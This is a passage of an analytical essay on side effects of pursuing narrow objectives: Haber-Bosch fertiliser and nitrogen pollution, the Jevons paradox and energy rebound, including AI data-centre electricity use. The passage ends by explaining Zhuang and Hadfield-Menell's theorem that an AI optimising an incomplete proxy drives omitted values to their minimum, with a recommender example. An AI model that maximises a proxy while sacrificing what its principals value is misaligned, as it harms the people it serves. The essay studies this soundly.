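The two atoms in a nitrogen molecule are very tightly bound, so nitrogen reacts with hydrogen extremely slowly at room temperature. Heat speeds up the reaction but also breaks down the ammonia it produces. High pressure favours ammonia, because the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two, which take up less room. As a compromise, modern plants run at about 400 to 500 °C and 100 to 250 atmospheres, with an iron catalyst. Only about 15 to 20% of the gas reacts on each pass, so the plant cools the mixture until the ammonia turns liquid, then sends the remaining gas through again.

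Haber demonstrated the process to the chemical company BASF on 2 July 1909. According to American Scientist, his apparatus made about a pint of liquid ammonia in five hours, at 200 atmospheres with an osmium catalyst. Carl Bosch, an engineer at BASF, made the process work on an industrial scale. The geographer Vaclav Smil (1999) dates the start of commercial production to 9 September 1913.

Most of the hydrogen comes from natural gas and steam:

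CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3 H₂

CO + H₂O → CO₂ + H₂

These reactions give four molecules of hydrogen for each molecule of carbon dioxide. Making a tonne of ammonia this way therefore produces about a tonne of carbon dioxide, plus more from the fuel that heats the plant. Plants that use coal, as most in China do, emit nearly twice as much in total. Electricity can also split hydrogen from water, as a Norwegian company did with hydropower from the 1920s, but this method has usually cost more.

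In *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, Erisman, Sutton and Galloway (2008) estimate that making ammonia takes at least 32 megajoules of energy per kilogram of nitrogen, about as much as a litre of petrol contains. Ammonia production accounts for 1 to 2% of the world's energy use.

### How many people it feeds

According to Smil, crops and the animals that eat them supply almost nine-tenths of the protein people eat. Bacteria, rain, manure and crop residues provide about half of the nitrogen those crops need, and synthetic fertiliser has to provide the rest. He concludes that almost two-fifths of the world's population in 1999 would not have been alive without it.

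Erisman and colleagues start from land. They estimate that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. They assume that without extra nitrogen, other improvements such as better seeds would have raised productivity by only 20%. In simplified form, the share of people who depend on synthetic nitrogen is

share = 1 − 1.9 × (1 + g) / 4.3

where g is the improvement that would have happened anyway. With g at 20% the share is 47%, close to the 48% they published. But nobody can observe g. If it were 50%, the share would be 34%, and if it were zero, 56%.

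Diet affects the estimate just as much, because growing feed for animals takes far more nitrogen than growing the same protein for people to eat directly. If everyone ate food that needed a quarter less cropland, each hectare could support a third more people without synthetic nitrogen. The share of people who depend on it would then fall from 47% to 29%, which is still more than 2 billion people today. The calculation also leaves out ploughing more land, which would feed more people at the expense of forests and grassland.

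### Where a hundred units of nitrogen go

Suppose that a farmer spreads a hundred kilograms of nitrogen. *Self-fertilizing crops* estimates that harvested crops worldwide take up about 35% of the synthetic nitrogen that farmers apply. *Global temperature change potential of nitrogen use in agriculture* gives standard factors for most of the losses. Together they produce this rough balance:

| Where the nitrogen goes | Kilograms | What happens next |
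|---|---|---|
| Harvested crops | 35 | People or animals eat it |
| Nitrate in draining water | 30 | It reaches groundwater, rivers and the sea |
| Ammonia gas | 10 | It forms fine particles or falls on other land |
| Nitrous oxide | 1 | It warms the climate and destroys ozone |
| Other nitrogen oxides | 0.5 | They contribute to smog |
| The remainder | 23.5 | Most becomes ordinary nitrogen gas, and some stays in the soil |

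Erisman and colleagues cite an estimate that about 40% of the lost nitrogen turns back into nitrogen gas, which is harmless but wastes the energy used in fixing it. That would be 26 of the 65 kilograms lost, close to the remainder in the table. The factors are averages, and in dry places hardly any nitrate drains away. *Nitrogen use efficiency* puts the total loss at 50% rather than 65%. Some of the disagreement may come from definitions, because many researchers also count manure and the nitrogen that bacteria fix, as *Cost-effective mitigation of nitrogen pollution from global croplands* does.

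Much of the harvested nitrogen goes to livestock. In 2005 farmers used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen, but people ate only 17 million tonnes of nitrogen in crops, meat and dairy. Most of that then went into sewage, a loss Crookes had complained about.

### Effects on water, air and climate

Nitrogen and phosphorus that reach the sea make algae grow. When the algae die, they sink, and the bacteria that decompose them use up the oxygen in the deep water. Fish and shrimp leave or die. One of these "dead zones" forms every summer in the Gulf of Mexico, where the Mississippi carries nutrients from Midwestern farms and cities. It has covered just over 5,200 square miles on average, with a record of nearly 8,800 in 2017, according to WWNO's *This summer’s ‘dead zone’ in the Gulf will be larger than average* (2026).

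In 2026 scientists forecast a Gulf dead zone of 7,027 square miles but measured 1,332, the second-smallest area in 40 years. MarineLink's *Gulf Hypoxic Zone Found to Be Smaller Than Expected* explains that a tropical storm had stirred oxygen into the deep water just before the survey, so the small area does not show that the problem is nearly solved. A better sign is that a joint federal and state task force reported meeting its target of cutting the nitrogen in the river by 20%. It also aims to bring the dead zone's five-year average below 1,900 square miles by 2035, using an average so that one stormy year cannot decide the result.

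Chesapeake Bay also had an unusually small dead zone, which peaked at 8.3 cubic kilometres, against a median of 15.2 in earlier years. Shore Daily News' *Drought leads to smaller Chesapeake Bay dead zone this year* (2026) reports that researchers credited low river flow and favourable weather as well as long-term cuts in nutrients.

Nitrate also gets into drinking water. The World Health Organization's guideline is 50 milligrams per litre, which protects bottle-fed babies from a condition in which their blood carries too little oxygen. Lower levels may also be harmful. Jörg Schullehner and colleagues followed 2.7 million Danish adults and reported in 2018 that those with more than about 9 milligrams per litre in their water had a 16% higher risk of bowel cancer than those with the least. Like the studies of lead and heart disease, this comparison cannot prove cause. Stopping the pollution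 may take a long time to help, because nitrate can take decades to sink through soil and rock to the groundwater. *Global patterns of nitrate storage in the vadose zone* therefore uses estimates of leaching for the whole twentieth century.

Little of the lost nitrogen escapes as nitrous oxide, but over a century this gas warms the climate about 265 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. For every 100 kilograms of nitrogen applied, the field gives off 1 kilogram as nitrous oxide, and about another 0.2 kilograms forms later from nitrate that drains away. Including the oxygen in the molecule, this is about 1.9 kilograms of the gas, equivalent to roughly 500 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Making the fertiliser from natural gas emits perhaps another 220 kilograms, so eliminating factory emissions would still leave about 70% of the warming.

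In 2009 a group led by Johan Rockström proposed nine "planetary boundaries", global limits on human pressures such as carbon dioxide and land clearance beyond which the risk of large and lasting damage rises. The usual boundary for nitrogen is 62 million tonnes of deliberately fixed nitrogen a year. A 2023 assessment put the actual amount at about 190 million, including what bacteria fix on crops such as soybeans. The latest assessment, Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026*, produced with the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reports that people have crossed seven of the nine boundaries, including the one for nitrogen and phosphorus flows.

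The total amount of nitrogen fixed worldwide is only a rough guide to the harm, because most of the damage depends on where the nitrogen goes. Many African fields have too little nitrogen, and adding some there would do much more good than adding the same amount in Iowa. The harm also comes from nitrogen that escapes, so the world could safely fix more if it wasted less.

### The wider list of consequences

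The Consilience Project uses fertiliser as its main evidence that progress harms what people leave out of their goals. It lists far more effects, over thirty in all, including obesity, antibiotic overuse, the growth of cities and the clearing of the Amazon. It accepts that the causal links vary in strength, but does not say how much of each effect it attributes to fertiliser.

Polluted water, nitrous oxide and ammonia are clearly effects of the nitrogen. They occur even in Denmark, where the population has grown slowly. Some other problems have a different source. Cadmium in fertilised soil, for example, comes mainly from phosphate rock, which the Haber-Bosch process doesn't use. Pesticides, irrigation and new crop varieties spread alongside synthetic nitrogen and made it more useful, but farmers could have used any of them without it.

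The longest causal chain links fertiliser to population growth, then to demand for cheap beef, and then to cattle ranches in the Amazon. The early steps are plausible, although vaccines and cleaner water also let the population grow. The last step is much weaker. Between 2004 and 2012, deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by more than 80% as Brazil protected more forest and enforced its laws better, even though the world's population and fertiliser use kept rising. Fertiliser may have helped create the demand for beef, but the government could largely decide whether ranchers met it by clearing forest.

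Another item is a hundredfold increase in resource use per person, "due to population growth". This can't be right as stated, because a per-person figure is already divided by population. In its notes, the Consilience Project dates the increase from the Industrial Revolution, which began more than a century before the first Haber-Bosch plant. The increase since synthetic fertiliser was introduced is far smaller. Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues estimated in 2009 that people used a little over twice as much material per head in 2005 as in 1900.

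Factories can also turn ammonia into nitric acid, which is used to make both fertiliser and explosives. Synthetic ammonia allowed Germany to keep fighting in the First World War after the Allies cut it off from Chilean nitrate. Erisman and colleagues link ammonia synthesis to between 100 and 150 million deaths in the wars of the twentieth century. That is far too many to blame on ammonia, because it is roughly the number of people who died in all those wars, including from hunger and disease, and armies had made explosives from mined nitrate before. To measure ammonia's effect, we would need to know how many fewer people would have died if explosives had been scarcer, and nobody knows that. These deaths belong in a judgement of Haber's invention, but they were not a side effect of feeding crops.

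### Choosing a comparison

Whether fertiliser has done more good than harm depends on what we compare it with. When critics say that farming without synthetic nitrogen would destroy more forest, the Consilience Project replies that they wrongly assume the population would be just as large in a world where nobody had invented the fertiliser. That is a fair reply, but if we count the forest saved by a smaller population, we must also count the billions of people who would be missing. Some philosophers think that a good life benefits the person who lives it, while others think that nobody loses by never being born. Even on the second view, fertiliser did some good, because without it some of the people who were still born would have gone hungry.

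A second comparison is a world that stops using synthetic nitrogen now. Sri Lanka came close to trying this in April 2021, when its government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser and pesticides. The government began lifting the ban within months, and the next main rice harvest fell by more than a third. The ban was sudden and included pesticides, so it was a poor test of a gradual change. The Consilience Project recommends regenerative farming, which rebuilds the soil with compost, cover crops and rotation. These methods can reduce the need for synthetic fertiliser, but the project does not show that they could replace all of it. Smil argues that even the most careful recycling and the widest planting of beans and clover could not supply enough nitrogen for poor, crowded countries.

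The most useful comparison for a government is with growing the same crops while wasting less fertiliser. To make it, the government has to decide whose losses count. Crookes was worried about people who ate wheat, and wrote of keeping the "great Caucasian race" foremost. An Iowa farmer's accounts include the maize but not a Louisiana fisherman's lost shrimp catch. Nitrous oxide stays in the air for more than a century, so much of its harm will fall on people who are not yet alive.

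A lost catch of fish, a case of cancer and a loaf of bread are hard to compare, so economists usually give each a price. In 2011 the *European Nitrogen Assessment*, the work of about 200 experts, estimated that nitrogen pollution caused €70 to €320 billion of damage a year in the European Union, more than twice the extra income that farmers earned from nitrogen fertiliser. This comparison is a weak case for giving up fertiliser, because the damage includes pollution from engines and power stations, and farm income is a poor measure of what food is worth to people who would otherwise go without it.

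The first kilograms of nitrogen on a poor field add a lot of grain, while the last ones on a rich field add little and mostly escape. Fertiliser as a whole can therefore be worth far more than the damage it does, even though some of what farmers use does more harm than good.

### How much of the harm is avoidable

A farmer may have good reasons to use too much fertiliser. Suppose that an extra 30 kilograms of nitrogen costs $30 a year and makes no difference to the harvest in three years out of four. In the fourth year, it adds a tonne of maize worth $180. Over four years, the farmer spends $120 and makes a net gain of $60, but at least 90 kilograms of nitrogen are wasted. If each wasted kilogram does more than 67 cents of damage to other people, those people lose more than the farmer gains.

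Denmark has greatly reduced nitrogen pollution through regulation. From the 1980s it limited how much nitrogen farmers could use on each crop, made them store manure until plants could use it, and required crops that take up leftover nitrogen in autumn. Tommy Dalgaard and colleagues reported in *Policies for agricultural nitrogen management* (2014) that the average surplus, the nitrogen that enters farms minus what leaves in their products, had fallen from about 170 kilograms per hectare to under 100 in thirty years. Leaching from fields halved, and the country maintained its farm production. But the limits eventually hurt farmers, who complained that their wheat contained too little protein, and in 2016 the government relaxed the rules.

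Many farmers in China were using more nitrogen than even their own profits justified. In *Pursuing sustainable productivity with millions of smallholder farmers* (2018), Zhenling Cui and colleagues described a ten-year campaign that gave about 21 million farmers advice suited to their local soil and climate. The farmers' yields rose by about 11%, while they used 15 to 18% less nitrogen.

Part of the harm came from ignorance. The Chinese farmers were wasting money on excess fertiliser and needed only better information to use less. Much of the rest arises because the farmers who control fertiliser use would have to pay for cuts that mainly help other people. Cuts by Midwestern farmers, for example, would mainly help people on the Gulf coast, and Denmark needed laws to get such cuts made. Some nitrogen will escape even from a well-run farm, because rain dissolves nitrate and soil bacteria make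 nitrous oxide. Reducing that remaining pollution would mean growing less food, at least until people eat differently or waste less.

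## Energy efficiency and rising energy use

The Chinese farmers who grew more grain with less fertiliser reduced the harm by wasting less. Governments hope to do the same with energy by requiring more efficient engines, boilers and light bulbs. But these cost less to run, so people may run them more. The extra use cancels some of the saving, and in principle people could end up using more energy than before.

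### Jevons and British coal

In the 1860s many people in Britain feared that the country's cheap coal would run out. Others expected better engines and furnaces to make it last, since even a good steam engine did only about a sixth of the work its coal could theoretically do. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that greater efficiency would instead make Britain use up its coal faster.

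Jevons pointed out that an industry's coal use is the number of factories multiplied by the coal each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and investors build more furnaces. The price of iron falls, people buy more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Even if that does not happen within the iron industry, cheap iron helps other industries grow, and they burn coal too.

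The history of the steam engine seemed to prove Jevons right. Thomas Savery's engine of around 1700 wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so it burned almost no coal in total. Later engineers rated an engine by how many pounds of water it could raise one foot on 84 pounds of coal. Jevons's figures rise from 5.6 million pounds for an average early engine to 80 million for the best engines less than a hundred years later. That is an increase from under 1% of the coal's heat put to use to nearly 10%. Each improvement made steam worth using for more jobs, and Jevons expected ploughs and ocean shipping to come next.

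His most striking figures come from Scotland, where ironmasters had begun to blow heated air into their furnaces. They cut the coal needed for each ton of iron to less than a third, yet their total coal use rose tenfold. Iron production must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. Saving coal is unlikely to explain all of that growth, because the hot blast also allowed the Scots to smelt a plentiful local ore that had been hard to use, and railways were creating a huge new market for iron.

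Jevons did not apply his argument to household coal fires, which burned about a third of the total. He thought most of the coal saved there would stay in the ground. Popular versions of the "Jevons paradox" often leave out this exception. FutureLearn's *Unanticipated outcomes*, a page from a University of Reading course, applies the paradox to lighting, heating and transport, and says that more efficient devices often fail to reduce total energy use.

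British coal production did keep rising, from about 100 million tons in 1865 to a peak of 287 million in 1913. But Jevons was wrong to think that industry had no substitute for coal. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* notes that he failed to foresee oil and hydroelectric power, and that John Maynard Keynes later called his forecast of scarcity "overstrained and exaggerated".

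### Measuring the rebound

The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that people lose because they use a cheaper service more. As a formula, it is

R = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

Suppose a woman drives 10,000 kilometres a year in a car that uses 10 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres, so she burns 1,000 litres. She buys a new car that uses a fifth less, or 8 litres per 100 kilometres. If she drove the same distance, she would save 200 litres a year. But each kilometre now costs less, so she drives 10,625 kilometres and burns 850 litres. She saves only 150 litres, so the rebound is 1 − 150/200, or 25%.

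If she drove 13,000 kilometres instead, she would burn 1,040 litres, 40 more than with the old car. The actual saving would be −40 litres and the rebound 120%. Economists call a rebound above 100% "backfire". It would happen here if she drove more than 12,500 kilometres, a quarter further than before.

How much further people drive depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which driving increases when its cost per kilometre falls by 1%. If e is constant and fuel is the only cost that changes, total fuel use F depends on fuel per kilometre f as follows:

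F ∝ f^(1−e)

If e is 0.27, cutting f by a fifth reduces fuel use by 15%, as in the first example. Fuel use rises only if e is greater than 1. For a small improvement in efficiency, the rebound equals e.

The extra driving is the direct rebound. If the driver spends her petrol savings on a flight, the fuel for that flight is an indirect rebound. When millions of drivers buy less petrol, the price of oil falls and other people buy more of it. Industries that use a lot of energy may also grow, as Jevons described. The economy-wide rebound includes all these effects.

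Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, explain how to estimate the part of the rebound effect that works through the oil price. If d is the elasticity of demand for oil and s the elasticity of supply, buyers elsewhere use roughly d/(d + s) of the oil saved. That share is 29% if d is 0.4 and s is 1, and 75% if d is 0.6 and producers hardly adjust their output, with s at 0.2. The economists consider 20 to 30% most likely. The share is always below 100%, so a fall in the oil price can't cause backfire by itself.

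### Driving, heating and light

Most studies of driving measure how people respond to changes in the price of petrol. Gillingham and colleagues selected those with the most reliable methods, including these:

| Drivers | Elasticity | Implied direct rebound |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1997–2001 | 0.045 | about 5% |
| Canada, 1990–2004 | 0.08 | 8% |
| California, new cars, 2001–2009 | 0.23 | 23% |
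| Germany, 1997–2009 | 0.458 | 46% |

When studies of household electricity are included, most estimates of the rebound are between 5 and 25%. These estimates assume that drivers respond to a more efficient car as they would to cheaper petrol, and researchers disagree about whether they do. The estimates also cover only the short and medium run. Over a longer period, people can move further from work, so the full rebound may be larger.

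Good evidence on heating is scarcer. In 2017 Erdal Aydin and colleagues compared the gas use of more than half a million Dutch homes with the use predicted from their energy ratings. They estimated the rebound at about 27% for homeowners and 41% for tenants. Tenants tend to be poorer, and a family that could not afford to keep warm before has more reason to turn up the heating. But such comparisons depend on accurate predictions. If people in badly insulated homes were already burning less gas than the ratings implied, insulation will save less than predicted, and the difference will look like a rebound.

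The economist Lucas Davis analysed a trial that gave American households more efficient washing machines and found that the households washed only slightly more clothes, with an elasticity of 0.06. In Mexico, Davis and two colleagues studied a government programme that paid people to replace old appliances. Electricity use fell by just 7% in homes that got a new refrigerator and rose in homes that got a new air conditioner. Gillingham and colleagues warn that the new appliances may also have been bigger or quieter, so people may have used them more for reasons other than efficiency.

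Over long periods, use can grow enormously. The economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated in 2006 that between 1800 and 2000 the price of artificial light in Britain fell to less than one three-thousandth of its starting level, while each person came to use about 6,500 times as much light. In 2010 Jeffrey Tsao and colleagues found that over three centuries people in many countries spent a roughly constant 0.7% of national income on light.

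If people spend a fixed share of their income on light, then when efficiency halves its cost, they use twice as much and save no energy, which is a rebound of exactly 100%. The energy used for lighting would then grow only because incomes grew. Even 100% may be too high, because people also wanted more light as they moved to cities and worked longer after dark. Gillingham and colleagues object that historical records of this kind can't show how much of the growth was due to efficiency. People who already have enough light in every room have little use for more, and recent experience also suggests a smaller rebound. Electricity use per person in American homes fell by about 7% between 2010 and 2016, and Davis attributes much of the fall to LED bulbs.

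### Whole economies

*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 estimates of the total rebound. For 21 of these, researchers described an economy with a large set of equations for firms, households and trade, then compared the solutions with and without an improvement in energy efficiency. The average rebound in these studies was 58%. The other 12 studies used historical data or different kinds of model and averaged 71%. Brockway and colleagues conclude that the rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings.

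Estimates vary widely around these averages. In one model, a 5% improvement in energy efficiency by all Scottish producers led to a rebound of more than 130%. In a similar model of the whole United Kingdom, the rebound was about 30%, largely because Scotland exports so much electricity to the rest of Britain, while the United Kingdom exports little. Nearly all the models also treat efficiency improvements as free. If people have to pay for them, they have less money to spend on other things that use energy.

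The average of 71% depends heavily on two studies. One estimated rebounds for 40 countries and regions, ranging from −2,716% in Brazil to 636% in Indonesia, and counts as 150% in the average. Without that study, the average falls to 64%. The other found a rebound of 90% in the short run but −36% in the long run, and the average uses the short-run figure. Leaving out the first study and using the long-run figure from the second would reduce the average to 52%.

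Brockway and colleagues give most weight to two other results. Terry Barker and colleagues added governments' planned efficiency policies to a model of the world economy and estimated a rebound of about 50% by 2030. Stephan Bruns and colleagues used American data from 1973 to 2016 to find changes in energy use that neither prices nor economic growth could explain. They treated these as changes in efficiency and found that the energy savings disappeared after four years. In 2022 some of the same researchers applied a similar method to the United States and four European countries and estimated a rebound of 78 to 101% after two years. The method requires few assumptions about how an economy works, but it doesn't measure efficiency directly, so the results could be wrong if some of the unexplained changes had other causes, such as a shift from factories to offices.

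Gillingham and colleagues reject claims of backfire and do not expect the total rebound to exceed 60% in most cases. They get 60% by adding 30% for households' own responses, 25% for lower fuel prices and 5% for economic growth. This is close to the economic models' average of 58%, so the two reviews disagree less about the usual size of the rebound than their conclusions suggest. They disagree more about whether to believe estimates near 100% and whether a large rebound is bad. Brockway and colleagues worry that plans for limiting climate change rely on savings that will not happen. In 2012 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, assumed an economy-wide rebound of only 10%.

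The total effect of efficiency gains on energy use is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same world economy without them. Between 1971 and 2018, the world's energy use grew about two and a half times while its economic output grew more than four times, so people produced much more with each unit of energy but still used more overall. But incomes and population also rose over that period, and energy use might have grown even faster with less efficient machines.

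Researchers can give washing machines to some households and not to others, but they can't find a second economy that is unaffected by the price of oil. Models use assumptions in place of that comparison. The most important assumption is how easily firms can substitute energy for workers and other inputs. If firms can substitute very easily, the model predicts backfire. If they always need energy and other inputs in fixed proportions, it predicts no rebound.

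### AI computing

The cost of AI computing is falling much faster than the cost of light did. Enlit World (2026) reports an IEA finding that the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet electricity use by data centres, which house the computers for AI and other online services, rose by 17% in 2025, and use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%.

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours. That was 1.5% of the world's electricity use, by the IEA's count. Data centres' use grew by about 70 TWh that year, less than a tenth of the growth in world demand. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026).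 The IEA's most recent forecast is that data centres will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, with AI causing some three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

Cheaper computing may have caused the increase. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had apparently needed far less computing than its rivals. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, responded that this was another case of the Jevons paradox and that AI use would soar. Later that year Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford argued in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* that more efficient AI would not necessarily do less environmental harm, because people might use it more. Their paper describes how this could happen but does not measure it.

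Electricity figures alone are not enough to calculate the rebound. If the electricity per task fell by 90% in a year, the expected saving was 90%, and since electricity use rose by 50%, the rebound would be 1 + 50/90, or 156%. But this calculation assumes that without the improvement people would have used AI exactly as much as the year before. The models also became more capable, so people had more reasons to use them. The tasks changed too. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks* mentions the growth of energy-intensive uses as well as the growing number of users. An AI agent working through a long job, for example, can use far more computing than a chatbot answering one question.

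Companies also build data centres for customers they expect to have later. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on data centres and other investments in 2025. Their spending now exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026). Much of this spending reflects a bet on what future AI systems will be able to do, as well as demand for today's cheaper systems.

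Saving electricity alone makes AI only slightly cheaper. Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and draws 1.3 kilowatts, including cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity costs about $4,600 over its life, or 13% of the total cost. Halving its electricity use would reduce the total by less than 7%. But better software often also allows the same chip to do more tasks, which reduces the much larger cost of the chip per task.

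Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that, as computing got cheaper between 2010 and 2018, the world's data centres increased their computing work more than sixfold but their electricity use by only about 6%. Cheaper computing alone therefore probably does not explain the recent increase in electricity use. The lower cost was still necessary, because at the old cost per task hardly anyone could have paid for today's amount of computing, just as hardly anyone could afford to run Savery's engine.

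Shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections now limit how fast data centres can grow. While these shortages last, more efficient software may save no electricity, because a company with customers waiting will keep every available chip running and use the improvement to serve more of them.

### Success or failure?

Whether a rebound counts as a failure depends on the objective. Suppose a government pays to insulate a family's house in order to reduce gas use, and the family then heats the house to a comfortable temperature. The family has got what it wanted, but the government has saved less gas than it wanted. Likewise, if a company makes computing cheaper in order to sell more of it and use rises sharply, the company has succeeded, but a government that was relying on the same improvement to save electricity has failed.

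Jevons called the growth in coal use "gratifying in the present", because it made Britain richer, but feared that it would bring prosperity to an early end.

Gillingham and colleagues argue that a rebound is usually a benefit, because people choose the extra driving or heating and presumably value it. The exception is when it harms others more than it benefits them. The driver in the earlier example drives an extra 625 kilometres. If petrol costs $1.50 a litre, the new car reduces the cost of each kilometre from 15 cents to 12. The first extra kilometre is worth almost 15 cents to her and the last only 12, so she gains an average of about 1.5 cents per kilometre, or roughly $9 in all. The extra 50 litres of petrol produce 115 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Leaving aside fuel taxes and traffic jams, the extra driving does more harm than good if a tonne of carbon dioxide causes more than about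 $80 of damage. At the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of about $190, the extra driving is a net loss, but the new car is still an improvement because total fuel use falls by 150 litres.

Knowing more would not have prevented most of this harm. Ironmasters who read Jevons had no reason to build fewer furnaces. A single ironmaster who wanted to save coal for later generations would have lost business to his competitors, so control was divided, as it was with smog. By contrast, a government that wants to limit emissions but only sets efficiency standards is using a proxy objective, even though it has long had the means to limit emissions directly.

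### Carbon prices and caps

A carbon price makes people pay for the emissions that remain after an efficiency improvement. A price of about $160 a tonne would raise petrol from $1.50 to about $1.88 a litre, which would bring the driver's cost per kilometre back to 15 cents and remove her reason to drive more. Some rebound might remain elsewhere, because the government would spend the revenue or return it to taxpayers, who would spend it on other things.

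Brockway and Sorrell (2021) list carbon taxes and higher efficiency targets among the possible responses to rebound. In 2019, the IEA included a smaller correction in one of its scenarios, raising fuel duty just enough to stop lower demand for oil from making petrol cheaper. Drivers would still have paid less per kilometre as their cars became more efficient. Brockway and colleagues found no mention of a similar adjustment for other fuels.

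Gillingham and colleagues oppose policies designed specifically to reduce rebound, because they may discourage activities that do more good than harm. A carbon price largely avoids that problem. It makes driving on petrol more expensive but hardly affects someone who drives an electric car charged with wind power. Targeting emissions rather than energy use matters because the two don't always fall together. In a model of one Nordic economy, more efficient homes reduced total energy use but increased carbon emissions. The homes saved electricity that was already very clean, while some of the other activities that expanded used fossil fuels.

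Under a cap, the government issues a fixed number of permits to emit carbon dioxide, and companies can trade them. The European Union does this for power stations and heavy industry. If one factory becomes more efficient, it needs fewer permits, so the price of permits falls and other companies use the spare ones. Efficiency makes the cap cheaper to meet, but it doesn't reduce total emissions unless the government also issues fewer permits. By the formula, the rebound in emissions is 100%, yet total emissions stay at the level the government chose. The cap can still fail if companies move production to places it doesn't cover.

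Many of the new data centres will be in places without a strict cap. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, the IEA expects natural gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030, and coal to supply about half for Chinese AI data centres. The IEA also projects that data centres' worldwide emissions will rise by 70% by then, while their electricity use doubles. Emissions per kilowatt-hour would therefore fall by about 15%, far too little to offset the growth in use.

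## A content recommender and a feedback controller: where harm elsewhere can be proved

In a mathematical model, we can change the objective and keep everything else the same. We couldn't do that in the historical cases, so we could only estimate what a different objective would have changed. A recent result about artificial intelligence proves that pursuing an incomplete objective can end in a loss. An older result about feedback control proves that suppressing some disturbances makes others worse, whatever the designer's objective. Both results depend on assumptions that may not hold in the real world.

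### An objective that leaves things out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who uses a powerful machine to improve the world. She values several things, which they call attributes, and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. She cannot list everything she values, so she gives the machine a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes. The machine then keeps changing the world to raise its score on that proxy.

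By Theorem 1, if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one of them were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score. It would therefore not have settled on that state.

The missing attributes shrink only because they use resources that would produce a higher score elsewhere, so the proof does not require the machine to be hostile to anything.

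The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already made the point informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), writing that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be very bad if we care about one of them. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, replies that this is not obvious if the objective is only to reach ordinary values. A factory told to make as many widgets as possible will use everything it can get, but one told to make a hundred a day can stop at a hundred. Even then, the essay warns, a machine might go to extremes to make sure it never misses the target.

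In If Anyone Builds It, *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* generalises Russell's remark, saying that the best solution to any problem tends to lie at the extremes. It cites a theorem that when the objective and all the limits are linear, a problem that has a best solution has at least one at a corner of the permitted region. But a corner is dangerous only if the objective leaves something out. And when the limits are curved, the best solution may be a balanced one.

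### Four attributes of a recommender

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that ranks posts or videos. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

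To keep the numbers simple, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero. The system starts with posts in order of date, which gives high diversity and well-being but little revenue. It could then take this path:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 7.48 | 4 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.8 | 6.8 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
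| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Increasing the proxy at first raises true utility to 20, the highest possible. True utility then falls while the proxy keeps rising, so designers who looked only at the proxy would see steady progress. When the proxy reaches 96% of its maximum, true utility is back at its starting level, and it falls another 3.3 points as the proxy rises the last 4%.

The proxy stops helping because the squares make each extra point of an attribute use more resources than the last. Raising revenue from 2 to 3 uses 5 of the 100 units, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility gained per unit of resources an attribute's "sensitivity". In this example, it is 1/(2s) for an attribute with value s. At the start, it is 0.25 for revenue but only 0.07 for well-being, so exchanging some well-being for revenue is worthwhile. When all four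 attributes equal 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1 and no exchange can help.

Theorem 1 shows where the machine will end up, but not that this is worse than where it began. If it had started with three attributes at 1 and well-being at 9.85, true utility would have risen from 12.9 to 14.1.

Evidence about real recommenders is mixed. In an experiment Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023, some Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in chronological order for three months around the 2020 American election. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political views became no less polarised. Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter and found that its engagement-based ranking showed people more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed did, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Engagement was a poor proxy for what those users wanted, but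 this does not show that ranking by engagement harms society.

### How bad can it get?

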